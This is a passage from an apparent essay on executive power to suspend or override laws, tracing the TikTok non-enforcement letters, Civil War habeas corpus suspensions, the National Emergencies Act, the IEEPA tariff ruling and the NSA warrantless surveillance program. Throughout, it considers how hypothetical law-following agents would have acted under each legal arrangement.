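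President Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He also told the attorney general to write to each company that served TikTok, stating that the company had not violated the statute and was not liable. MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166* quotes this instruction. Apple and Google, which had removed TikTok from their app stores, restored it in February after receiving letters. Trump kept renewing the order until the delay had lasted about a year.

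Ten companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, received letters, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. The letters became public only in July 2025, after a freedom of information request. The fullest versions, dated April 5, appear in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). In them, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple and Google that they had "committed no violation of the Act" and could go on serving TikTok without legal liability. Her reason was Trump's finding that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his duties in national security and foreign affairs. She concluded that the Act was "properly read not to infringe" on his powers in those areas.

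Bondi also "irrevocably" gave up any claims the United States might have against Apple and Google for the period. Her letters of the same date to Amazon and Microsoft do not include this waiver. But she told all these companies that only the attorney general could enforce the Act, and that her department would go to court if necessary to protect that authority.

### Declining to enforce a law and permitting people to break it

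The best defense of the letters is that presidents have always had discretion over enforcement. No government can pursue every violation, so someone has to set priorities. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), law professor Josh Blackman saw Trump's orders as an escalation of what President Obama had done with immigration and health insurance. Jack Goldsmith notes in Executive Functions' *Trump’s Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* that Obama's administration also declined to enforce some marijuana laws. An opinion piece in the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, makes the narrower point that objections to Trump's motives or to TikTok itself do not settle whether a president may suspend the fines.

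This defense covers only part of what Bondi wrote. Declining to prosecute leaves the conduct illegal, whereas a dispensation permits it. Bondi claimed to grant a dispensation by assuring Apple that it had not violated the Act and could continue without violating it. In Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct*, Goldsmith calls this the dispensing power and compares it to a pardon for civil liability that covers future conduct as well as past. He cites *Kendall v. United States*, an 1838 case about a postmaster general who refused to pay mail contractors what Congress had ordered. The Supreme Court found no support for a dispensing power "in any part of the Constitution".

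Hundreds of statutes affect foreign relations or security, and Goldsmith argues that Bondi's appeal to national security would let a president ignore any of them he disliked. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, accepts that the president sometimes wins such conflicts. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, for instance, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use passports to make the president contradict his own position on the status of Jerusalem. But the Constitution expressly gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which the TikTok law regulates. Rozenshtein also rejects the claim that Bondi was merely interpreting the Act. A lawyer can choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only if the text is ambiguous, and Congress had specified exactly one extension, with conditions.

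These criticisms are persuasive even if the TikTok ban was a bad law, as the Test Act was. The letters were also less secure than James's letters patent, since Rozenshtein expects they would not bind a later administration. That left the companies dependent on Trump's goodwill. American Action Forum's *tiktok legal purgatory* warned that he could influence how TikTok moderated its content, because he could bring back the ban at any time without going to Congress or a court.

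### The sale and the lawsuit

The standoff ended on January 22, 2026, when investors including Oracle took over TikTok's US business in a deal Trump approved. ByteDance kept a 19.9 percent stake, as Masnick, Bode and colleagues report in *tiktok ban*. They add that government lawyers have since concluded that a separate law banning TikTok from federal devices no longer applies.

Two investors in rival technology companies sued in March 2026, and a former TikTok employee later joined them under a pseudonym. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that the extensions were illegal and that the deal leaves ByteDance and the American company working closely together, which Congress had prohibited. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they also allege that Trump turned down a bid that complied with the law and was worth $6 billion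 more, because the bidders had not supported him financially. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The government replied that the investors had sued too late and lacked standing, which in federal court requires a direct personal injury. In July the appeals court left that question to the judges who will hear the main case, and the suit was still open in mid-November 2026. The Test Act had avoided the problem of standing by letting anyone sue for the £500. Congress gave enforcement of the TikTok law to the attorney general, who works for the president, so the official who excused the companies was also the only one who could have enforced the law against them.

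Suppose that law-following agents had issued army commissions in 1686 and run Apple's app store in 2025. If the executive alone could release them from a statute, they would have commissioned Hales and restored TikTok as soon as the king or the attorney general sent a letter. If release required a court order, Apple's agents would have kept refusing, because the Supreme Court had just upheld the ban and no judge had authorized an exception. The English agents would have refused only until June 1686, when the bench James had remade approved. Requiring a statute would have been a stronger check in both cases, since Parliament would not relax the Test Act and Congress had allowed only one extension. Trump might have obtained that extension by exaggerating how close a sale was, but it would have lasted 90 days instead of a year.

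## Emergency powers granted by Congress: habeas corpus in the Civil War and the National Emergencies Act

Parliament never gave James II the exceptions he wanted, and Congress allowed only one TikTok extension. But legislatures often grant emergency powers in advance and let the executive decide when there is an emergency. Congress did this with imprisonment without trial during the Civil War, and has since done the same with more than a hundred other powers.

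### Habeas corpus

A writ of habeas corpus is a court order that makes a jailer bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. If the judge finds no legal ground for it, the prisoner goes free. Without the writ, a government could lock up its opponents and never charge them. Article I of the US Constitution allows the government to suspend the writ only when "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it". The clause does not specify which branch may suspend it.

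In Britain, Parliament itself had always decided when to suspend habeas corpus, typically for a year at a time. President Jefferson followed the same practice in 1807, when his former vice president, Aaron Burr, seemed to be raising a private army in the West. Jefferson's administration asked Congress for a suspension, and the same day the Senate approved one limited to three months and to people charged on oath with treason or other serious crimes. Three days later the House rejected it 113 to 19, as Barrett (2014), now a Supreme Court justice, recounts in *Suspension and Delegation*. Many members doubted there was a rebellion, and one called the plot "a little, petty, trifling, contemptible thing".

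### Lincoln and Merryman

Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, while Congress was out of session. President Lincoln authorized the army to suspend the writ of habeas corpus along the railroad lines between Washington and Philadelphia, which Union troops needed to reach the capital. At two in the morning on May 25, soldiers took John Merryman, a Maryland man, from his bed and locked him in Fort McHenry, near Baltimore. They accused him of treason and of being a lieutenant in an armed company hostile to the government.

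Merryman's lawyers petitioned Roger Taney, the Chief Justice of the United States, who also sat as a circuit judge in Maryland. Taney described what followed in *Ex parte Merryman*, his opinion for the circuit court. He ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to produce Merryman in court on May 27. Cadwalader instead sent a colonel with a letter in which he wrote that the president had authorized him to suspend the writ, and that any errors in such times should be "on the side of the safety of the country". Taney then sent a marshal to bring in Cadwalader for contempt of court, but the soldiers would not let the marshal through the gate. The marshal had the legal power to raise a posse of citizens, but Taney excused him from using one to attack the fort.

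Taney held that the president could neither suspend the writ nor authorize a general to do it. The suspension clause is in the part of the Constitution that deals with Congress, and Jefferson had assumed in 1807 that he needed Congress to suspend the writ. The English had forced the Crown to give up arbitrary imprisonment, and Taney could not believe that Americans had then given a president more power over their liberty than Queen Victoria had over her subjects' liberty. He was also troubled that Lincoln had made no public announcement and had left each decision to an army officer.

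The Federal Judicial Center notes that Taney did not order Merryman's release. He sent his opinion to Lincoln, and Merryman stayed in the fort until July. Although Taney had a court, a statute and a clear opinion, Cadwalader's soldiers followed orders, and none of them is known to have objected to turning away a federal marshal.

### Lincoln's defense

Lincoln gave two answers in his *Message to Congress in Special Session* of July 4, 1861. The first was necessity. Rebels were preventing the government from carrying out any federal law in nearly a third of the states, and Lincoln asked, "are all the laws, but one, to go unexecuted"? He suggested that a president who let the government collapse to respect one law would break his oath of office. Lincoln was defending an override here, since he conceded for the sake of argument that the detentions were illegal.

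Lincoln's second answer was that he had broken no law. He argued that the Constitution permits suspending habeas corpus during a rebellion, that there was a rebellion, and that the text does not say only Congress may suspend it. The framers wrote the clause for dangerous emergencies, he reasoned, so they could not have meant the danger to go unchecked until Congress could assemble.

This second argument is good, and Maryland's situation made it better. Washington lies between Maryland and Virginia, and Virginia was leaving the Union. If Congress alone could suspend the writ, rebels could protect themselves from detention by cutting the railroads to keep its members away. Lincoln wrote that they had intended to do this. The Union might not have been able to recover the capital if it fell, but Congress could always free Merryman later. Lincoln also told Congress what he had done and left any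 legislation to its judgment, which James II never did with Parliament.

But Lincoln had some control over when Congress met. He called the special session on April 15 and set it for July 4, eighty days later. Even without Congress, the army could have taken its evidence to the federal authorities in Maryland and asked for a warrant. Taney pointed out that the federal judge, prosecutor and marshal for Maryland all lived in Baltimore, a few miles from Merryman's house, and that nobody except the army had obstructed their work.

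The argument from Congress's absence also no longer applies once Congress reconvenes, yet Lincoln kept suspending the writ on his own authority for another twenty months, including periods when Congress was sitting. At most, the argument from absence justifies a temporary measure that lapses unless the legislature confirms it soon after it meets. Lincoln's argument from necessity has no such limit, and it resembles Chief Justice Herbert's view in 1686 that the king alone judged when necessity required an exception. Barrett reports that scholars and courts have overwhelmingly sided with Taney on who may suspend the writ.

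### The 1863 Act

On March 3, 1863, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus*, which authorized the president to suspend the writ anywhere in the country during the rebellion "whenever, in his judgment, the public safety may require it". Where the writ was suspended, an officer no longer had to bring a prisoner held under the president's authority to court. If the officer swore that he held the prisoner under that authority, the judge had to halt the case.

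The release therefore now came from Congress. Congress had also decided for itself that a rebellion existed, which nobody doubted. But it left the president to decide when, where and for how long public safety required a suspension. Barrett explains that the Act's wording was a deliberate compromise. Members who thought Lincoln had always had the power could read the Act as recognizing it, and those who disagreed could read it as a new grant.

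Some senators objected to handing the decision to the president. James Bayard of Delaware argued that the extent and duration of a suspension should be decided by legislation alone, and Lazarus Powell of Kentucky said he would not trust the power to any man, however good or wise. James Doolittle of Wisconsin countered by asking who could judge, two or six months ahead, where in a gigantic war the army would need a suspension. Doolittle was right that Congress could not pick the places in advance, but it could have set an expiry date, as Parliament usually did, and made Lincoln ask for a renewal. Lincoln used the power broadly. In September 1863 he suspended the writ for prisoners throughout the country whom the military held as spies, draft resisters or people who had helped the enemy.

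The Act did protect prisoners in places where the federal courts were working normally. The secretaries of state and war had to give the judges there a list of everyone they held, other than prisoners of war. If a grand jury ended its session without indicting a prisoner on the list, the judge had to order his release, provided he swore allegiance to the United States. An officer who disobeyed the order faced a fine of at least $500 and at least six months in jail. If the secretaries failed to supply a name within twenty days, any citizen could petition the judge for that prisoner's release.

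Lincoln's administration "blatantly ignored" the duty to supply lists, in Barrett's words, although Congress repeatedly asked it to comply. Another section of the Act gave officials less reason to worry about breaking the law by making any order of the president during the rebellion a defense against lawsuits and prosecutions over searches, arrests and imprisonment. The defense also covered arrests that soldiers had made before the Act passed.

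### Milligan

The protection for prisoners eventually helped one in Indiana. In October 1864 soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, a civilian, at his home and accused him of conspiring with a secret society to overthrow the government. A military commission sentenced him to hang. Meanwhile, a federal grand jury met in Indianapolis and adjourned without indicting him. Nine days before his scheduled execution, he petitioned the federal court there for release under the 1863 Act.

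In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lambdin Milligan was entitled to go free whether or not the government had put his name on a list of prisoners, because an official's failure to supply the list could not harm the prisoner. The Court also held that neither the president nor Congress could authorize a military commission to try a civilian in a state where the civil courts were open.

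Four of the nine justices agreed that Milligan should go free but thought Congress could have authorized military government during the war. They also disagreed with the majority about what a suspension does, according to *Exercise Of Military Authority*, a legal text on the Chest of Books website. The majority wrote that suspending the writ "does not authorize the arrest of any one" and only denies the prisoner a way to get out, while the four thought suspension gave the executive a positive power to arrest and detain.

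In the majority's view, a suspension is closer to an override than to an authorization that makes an arrest legal, because an arrest without legal grounds stays illegal while the courts lose their usual means of ending it. The minority holds that the suspension can make the arrest lawful, and legal scholars still disagree about this. Barrett cites Tyler's *Suspension as an Emergency Power* (2009) as holding that a suspension frees the executive from the ordinary rules of criminal process as well as from the courts.

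When a court limits a statutory power only after the emergency, its ruling protects future prisoners more than those already held. *Milligan* was a firm ruling, but it came after the war. The justices admitted that "the temper of the times" had not allowed calm deliberation during the rebellion. Milligan had spent about eighteen months in custody by the time he was released, and other prisoners had no ruling to rely on while the fighting lasted.

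### Suspension laws written in advance

Congress copied the 1863 model in six later statutes. Five of them allowed the executive to suspend habeas corpus in US territories if a rebellion or invasion ever occurred, rather than responding to a particular crisis. After Japan bombed Pearl Harbor in 1941, the governor of Hawaii suspended habeas corpus there under a 41-year-old law, with President Roosevelt's approval. The Congress that passed that law could not have considered whether the attack justified detaining people without trial.

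In Barrett's view, Congress must first find that a rebellion or invasion is under way and that public safety may require a suspension. It can then let the president decide when safety does require one. Of the seven acts, only the 1863 Act passes this test. The test is a sensible compromise because it lets the president choose the moment but stops Congress from leaving the power available for decades. However, it comes from the wording of the habeas clause, and most emergency powers have nothing to do with habeas corpus.

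### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s the United States was living under several emergencies that most people had forgotten. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in force, as Becky Little writes for History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the bank failures of 1933, Harry Truman another, and Richard Nixon the other two. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers that depended on the old declarations and set rules for new ones:

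1. The president declares a national emergency, publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president does not have to prove that one exists.
2. The declaration opens powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, and the president must specify which of them he is using. They range from freezing foreign assets to waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea, an example from The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.
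3. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice.
4. Congress can end the emergency earlier. Under the 1976 text, it could do so by a concurrent resolution, which passes by a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

The last step, which was supposed to make up for the looseness of the first, lasted seven years. Congress had reserved similar powers in many other statutes, including one that let either house reverse a decision not to deport someone. The House used that power against Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born man who had overstayed a student visa. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who could veto it.

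A concurrent resolution ending an emergency also bypassed the president, so it was unlikely to survive the ruling. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill. With every member voting, Congress could end an emergency under the original Act with 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate. It now needs 290 and 67 if the president vetoes the resolution. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress wants it to end.

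The border wall emergency shows the effect of the change. In February 2019, after Congress refused him the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, President Trump declared an emergency there and used it to take funds from military construction. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended it in March 2019, a month after it began. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress tried again in the fall, but the override failed in the Senate, 53 to 36.

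Congress appears to have ended only one emergency by resolution under the Act, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023. President Biden signed the resolution, and he had already planned to end the emergency the following month.

Yearly renewal has not ended many old emergencies either. The Preamble put the number at 48. The oldest on the Brennan Center for Justice's list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, concerns Iranian government property. President Carter declared it in November 1979, during the hostage crisis in Tehran, and the June 2026 list gives its latest renewal as November 2025, so the United States has had at least one emergency in force since 1979. Many of the others also support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, which members of both parties often want to keep, so long duration is not always a sign of abuse.

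New declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to a New York Times analysis in The Spokesman-Review, and Trump has far exceeded that rate in his second term. Presidents have an obvious reason to declare emergencies when doing so gives them useful powers. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

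Congress granted every power on the list, so a president who uses one within its terms is not defying the legislature as James II did. But the president decides that an emergency exists, renews it, and can veto a resolution to end it. Congress could instead let each emergency expire after a month or two unless both houses voted to continue it. The president would then need a majority in each house to keep the power, rather than just over a third of one house to sustain a veto. Congress could also let a court decide whether a power can be used, as some of its surveillance statutes do. Unlike the National Emergencies Act, South Korea's constitution lets a majority of legislators require the president to lift martial law, as they did in December 2024.

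### The tariff ruling

Even when a president can decide alone to invoke an emergency power, the wording of the statute limits what he can do with it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate many transactions with foreigners after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, and he used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. At one point, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

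On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that the president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. It relied instead on the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA, which are 16 words apart in a long list of presidential powers. Six justices found these words insufficient to authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts observed that when Congress delegates power over tariffs, it does so clearly and with limits. No president before Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the nearly fifty years since Congress passed it.

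This checked a president who had declared the emergency himself. Small businesses and a group of states could sue because they bore the cost of the tariffs, which gave them the standing that the TikTok investors have struggled to show. But the first tariffs had been in force for about a year by then, and the case was about what an emergency allows the president to do, not whether the trade deficit was an emergency. According to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Trump gave up the tariffs aimed at countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them. He could still use that declaration to invoke any other power that IEEPA does grant.

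### Germany's Enabling Act

Courts can enforce the terms of a grant only if the grant has terms. On March 23, 1933, the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It allowed Adolf Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was hardly free, because police had already arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers crowded around the deputies who remained. The police had used an emergency decree that President Hindenburg signed after the Reichstag building burned in February. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and the Reichstag renewed it. Unlike the American statutes, the Act let the executive issue its own releases, so requiring a statute no longer restrained the government.

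Law-following agents would have behaved very differently under these statutes. In 1807 they would have kept bringing prisoners to court, because the House had refused to suspend habeas corpus. Under the 1863 Act they would have stopped when Lincoln gave the order, but also sent the judges the lists that his officials withheld. Agents at the customs service in 2025 might have collected the tariffs or refused, since the meaning of IEEPA was uncertain enough to divide the judges. In Germany after March 1933 they would have carried out almost any order the cabinet published as a law.

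## Surveillance without warrants after September 2001

Since 1978, a judge has normally had to approve national security wiretaps inside the United States, whereas most emergency statutes leave the courts out of the decision. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush exempted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, from that rule. The exemption lasted more than five years, until first the surveillance court and then Congress authorized much of what the agency was doing.

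### The law in 2001

In the 1970s reporters exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and people sued over wiretaps that no judge had approved. AT&T, then the monopoly phone company, and some FBI agents became reluctant to carry out such wiretaps, according to Open Society Foundations (2006). The Ford administration then asked Congress for a law, so this reluctance helped produce the statute.

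The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a court of federal district judges chosen by the Chief Justice. It meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. To wiretap someone in the United States, the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Terrorist groups counted as foreign powers. An official who intentionally wiretapped people without statutory authority committed a crime.

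FISA already provided for emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006* describes the clause for physical searches, which let the attorney general authorize a search immediately if there was no time to get a court order and the facts would justify one. He had to tell a judge at the time and apply to the court within 24 hours. The clause for wiretaps worked the same way, and in December 2001 Congress extended its deadline to 72 hours. FISA also allowed 15 days of surveillance without a court order after a declaration of war, which was meant to give Congress time to amend the law.

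The emergency clause is a legalizing authorization, not an override. Congress approved the exception in advance, the attorney general decided when to use it, and a judge could end the surveillance a few days later.

Another statute protected telephone companies from lawsuits if they had either a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other officials. The certification had to state that the law required no warrant or court order and that the request met all statutory requirements. A company could rely on the certification without seeing the legal reasoning behind it, so an attorney general who was wrong about the law could still get the company's help.

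### The president's program

Soon after the attacks, the White House asked the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more, and he replied that it could not within its existing authority. On October 4, 2001, Bush signed an authorization that David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, had drafted. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) described the authorization's terms in a classified draft report that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, later leaked. The agency could collect the content of calls and emails without a court order if it had probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or was involved in terrorism. It could also collect metadata in bulk, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

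The authorization's wording was loose enough to cover calls between two people in the United States. When Addington pointed this out, Hayden applied a stricter limit of his own and told him that the NSA would not collect those calls, partly because it was a foreign intelligence agency and partly because it could easily get court orders for such cases.

Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and each renewal included a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. The inspectors general of five agencies described how the government produced these findings in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a paragraph, which a senior White House official had originally supplied, recommending that the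 president authorize the surveillance. Officials came to call these assessments the "scary memos". If the case for renewal did not look compelling, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more information or revisions. No CIA director refused to sign an assessment.

The threat was real, and analysts who worked on the later memos said the evidence for it was overwhelming. But weak cases for renewal were sent back to be strengthened, so the process was not designed to show when the emergency was over. Congress and the court had no part in the renewals.

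John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), supplied the main legal opinion on November 2, about four weeks after the program began. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He did not mention FISA's 15-day wartime clause, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

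Almost nobody could point out these gaps. Yoo was the only OLC lawyer the White House allowed to know about the program, and even his immediate superior did not know about it. When the NSA's top lawyer asked to see the opinion, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. The NSA's lawyers separately concluded that the program was legal but did not write down their reasons.

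### The attorney general's hospital bed

Yoo left in 2003. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith (whose criticism of the TikTok letters appears above) took over his work on the program. They decided that his memos did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing. They could find legal support for most of the program, but not for the bulk collection of Internet metadata. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with them, and Attorney General John Ashcroft did too on March 4, 2004. Ashcroft was hospitalized with a serious illness later that day, and Comey became acting attorney general.

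The authorization was due to expire on March 11. Comey refused to approve a renewal, even after Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of March 10, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside in intensive care with the renewal in an envelope. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the legal concerns, but said it didn't matter, "because I'm not the Attorney General", and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after about five minutes.

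Bush signed the renewal the next morning anyway. Gonzales certified that it was legal in place of the attorney general, and new language in the renewal asserted that the president's power as commander in chief displaced FISA and any other contrary law. If the Justice Department's lawyers were right about the metadata, this was an override in the strict sense, because the collection remained illegal and the president ordered it to continue.

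The NSA obeyed. When Addington asked Hayden, "Will you do it?", Hayden consulted his staff and went ahead. He thought the program was valuable, his own lawyers considered it legal, and he believed it had the support of the congressional leaders whom officials had briefed the day before. Three of those leaders later disputed that they had agreed to anything.

Senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI resisted. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted a letter by hand withdrawing the bureau from the program. He would resign if the president ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters too, and Comey believed that much of his staff would have followed him. Later that morning Mueller told Bush that he had to make sure the FBI acted lawfully, and that "a presidential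 order alone could not do that".

Bush gave way within a week, deciding on March 17 to drop the activities that the department considered unsupported. The NSA stopped collecting bulk Internet metadata on March 26 but continued to collect telephone records and the content of communications. The department now justified the content collection by arguing that Congress had expressly authorized targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda when it voted in September 2001 to allow force against the attackers.

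The episode is good evidence that human refusal can defeat an executive override, but it took a handful of officials whose departure would have caused a public scandal in an election year. By early 2007 more than 1,900 NSA employees had been cleared for the program, and there is no sign that their objections would have stopped it. However, Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, later said he had tipped off the *New York Times*, which revealed the wiretapping in December 2005.

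### Whether the emergency clause was too slow

The government's best argument for bypassing the court was that it was too slow. In a paper answering critics, the Department of Justice wrote that a FISA application needed numerous lawyers, legal briefs, two senior officials and a judge, and that "even 24 hours" could determine whether an attack succeeded. The NSA's inspector general put the average wait for an ordinary order at four to six weeks, long enough for terrorists to change their phone numbers.

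That is a strong objection to the ordinary procedure, but the emergency clause existed to avoid it. The government replied that in practice the clause did not allow surveillance to start at once, because the attorney general first had to be confident that the court would approve. NSA intelligence officers, NSA lawyers, Justice Department lawyers and a senior Defense Department official each reviewed a request before it reached him. The average wait was one to one and a half days.

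Much of this delay came from the government's own procedures. The clause required the attorney general to be satisfied about the facts, but it did not require a chain of reviews before he saw them. A president who wanted faster decisions could have stationed a team of lawyers at the NSA around the clock. Under the president's program, analysts still had to give an NSA manager a written justification, supporting information and a checklist for each phone number or email address in the United States. They could have sent much the same package to the attorney general.

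The number of targets is a better argument, but mainly for targets abroad. The NSA selected about 37,700 phone numbers and email addresses for content collection between October 2001 and January 2007, or roughly 20 a day, and no attorney general could have given that many requests serious attention. Only 8 percent of them, fewer than two a day, belonged to targets in the United States. The court approved more than 1,700 applications in 2003, so it could probably have handled those targets if Congress had paid for more lawyers and clerks.

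FISA had a real defect in how it treated foreign targets. Many terrorists abroad used email services based in the United States, and the statute's 1978 wording required the NSA to get a court order to read their messages there. Congress could fix this and was willing to help. It amended FISA in the Patriot Act in October 2001 and again in December, when it extended the emergency deadline. The NSA's top lawyer had written to Gonzales on September 20 about a proposal to let the president conduct surveillance without a court order, but investigators found no record of a reply. They heard that officials feared a public debate would reveal how the agency worked. That fear has some merit, but the same reasoning would justify keeping any proposed surveillance law from Congress.

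The need for speed cannot explain the bulk collection of metadata, because most of the people whose records the NSA gathered were not suspected of anything. It also cannot explain why the program ran for five years. At most, it supports an override for the few weeks Congress needed to act, and FISA already allowed 15 days of warrantless surveillance after a declaration of war.

The program's benefits are hard to measure. Hayden said it would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's work against terrorism, although many agents thought the leads were worth checking.

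The department continued to defend the program after it became public. In January 2006 Attorney General Gonzales, who had succeeded Ashcroft, called the surveillance "lawful in all respects" in his letter introducing the Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006). Bazan and Elsea (2006), two lawyers who advised Congress, thought it unlikely that a court would find that Congress had authorized the program, as Fox News reported of their *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*. No appeals court ever decided whether the program was lawful. Two district judges ruled against the government, but higher courts threw out both cases, one because the plaintiffs lacked standing and the other because the government was immune from the suit.

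### What the companies asked for

The NSA could not run the program alone, because private companies owned the cables and switches. Three of them, which the agency's inspector general calls Companies A, B and C, together carried about 81 percent of calls into and out of the country. NSA staff visited all three in October 2001 and told them that helping was voluntary. All three agreed within days and began work before they received any letter.

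Hayden sent the companies his first letters on October 16, telling them that the president had authorized their help with the attorney general's legal concurrence. But the letters came from the director of the NSA, and the statute called for a court order or a certification from the attorney general or another listed official. By the end of 2006 the agency had sent 147 letters to five companies.

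The companies that hesitated had mostly consulted their lawyers.

| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| A and B | Agreed in October 2001 and went on to supply content and metadata until the program ended. |
| C | Agreed in October 2001. In June 2003 it asked for a written opinion and an order from the attorney general, and it received a letter that August. |
| D | Supplied a little email content in 2003, then helped only under FISA. |
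| E | The chief executive agreed to supply call records for the 2002 Winter Olympics, but the general counsel later decided against it. |
| F | Asked the attorney general to certify the program's legality. The chief executive agreed to help, but the company stayed out because of the risk of lawsuits. |
| G | Wanted advice from an outside law firm, so the NSA dropped the request. |

The companies had relied on the attorney general's approval for more than two years. When Gonzales signed the authorization in the attorney general's place in March 2004, the NSA told them about the change in its next letters. The inspector general does not record that any of them stopped cooperating.

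On January 24, 2006, Gonzales sent companies A, B and C the certification that the statute described, more than four years after they started cooperating. By then the program was public and customers were preparing to sue. The certification did not satisfy one company, which told the government that it wanted a court order compelling it to hand over phone records. The surveillance court issued its first order for the records on May 24, and the NSA lost no data in the switch.

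If a presidential authorization could release them, law-following agents running the companies' networks would have started work in October 2001. If they had needed a court order, the NSA would have had to seek individual orders while it waited until July 2004 for bulk Internet metadata, May 2006 for phone records and January 2007 for most content. If only a statute could release them, they would also have helped at once with emergency wiretaps under FISA but refused the rest of the program. The certification of January 2006 would have been their hardest case, because it required them to decide whether to take the attorney general's word that no court order was necessary.

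### The surveillance court's record

The court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, according to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress. Judges also approve nearly all applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps, and the government usually withdraws or rewrites a weak request before a judge can reject it. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantial changes or withdrawals in about a quarter of applications over three months. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how the court handles requests about a single suspect, and even weaker evidence of how it handles requests that cover the whole country.

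The telephone records program rested on a request of that second kind. A section of the Patriot Act let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant because it could not find the useful ones without collecting them all. The court accepted this in May 2006 and renewed the order roughly every 90 days. By July 2013, 14 judges had approved it a total of 34 times. No judge wrote a full explanation of why the statute allowed the program until August 2013, after Snowden's leak had made it public.

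The judges tried to limit how analysts used the records. Analysts could search the database only for numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. In January 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The government admitted in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that it had described the list to the court inaccurately. Walton then made the agency ask permission for most searches, a restriction that lasted until September. But he let the collection continue, and he had learned of the violation only because the government reported it.

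Civil liberties groups could challenge the program only once they could prove that it affected them. Earlier in 2013, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that anyone had listened to them. One of Snowden's documents was an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all of its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could now show that the program affected it, and it sued.

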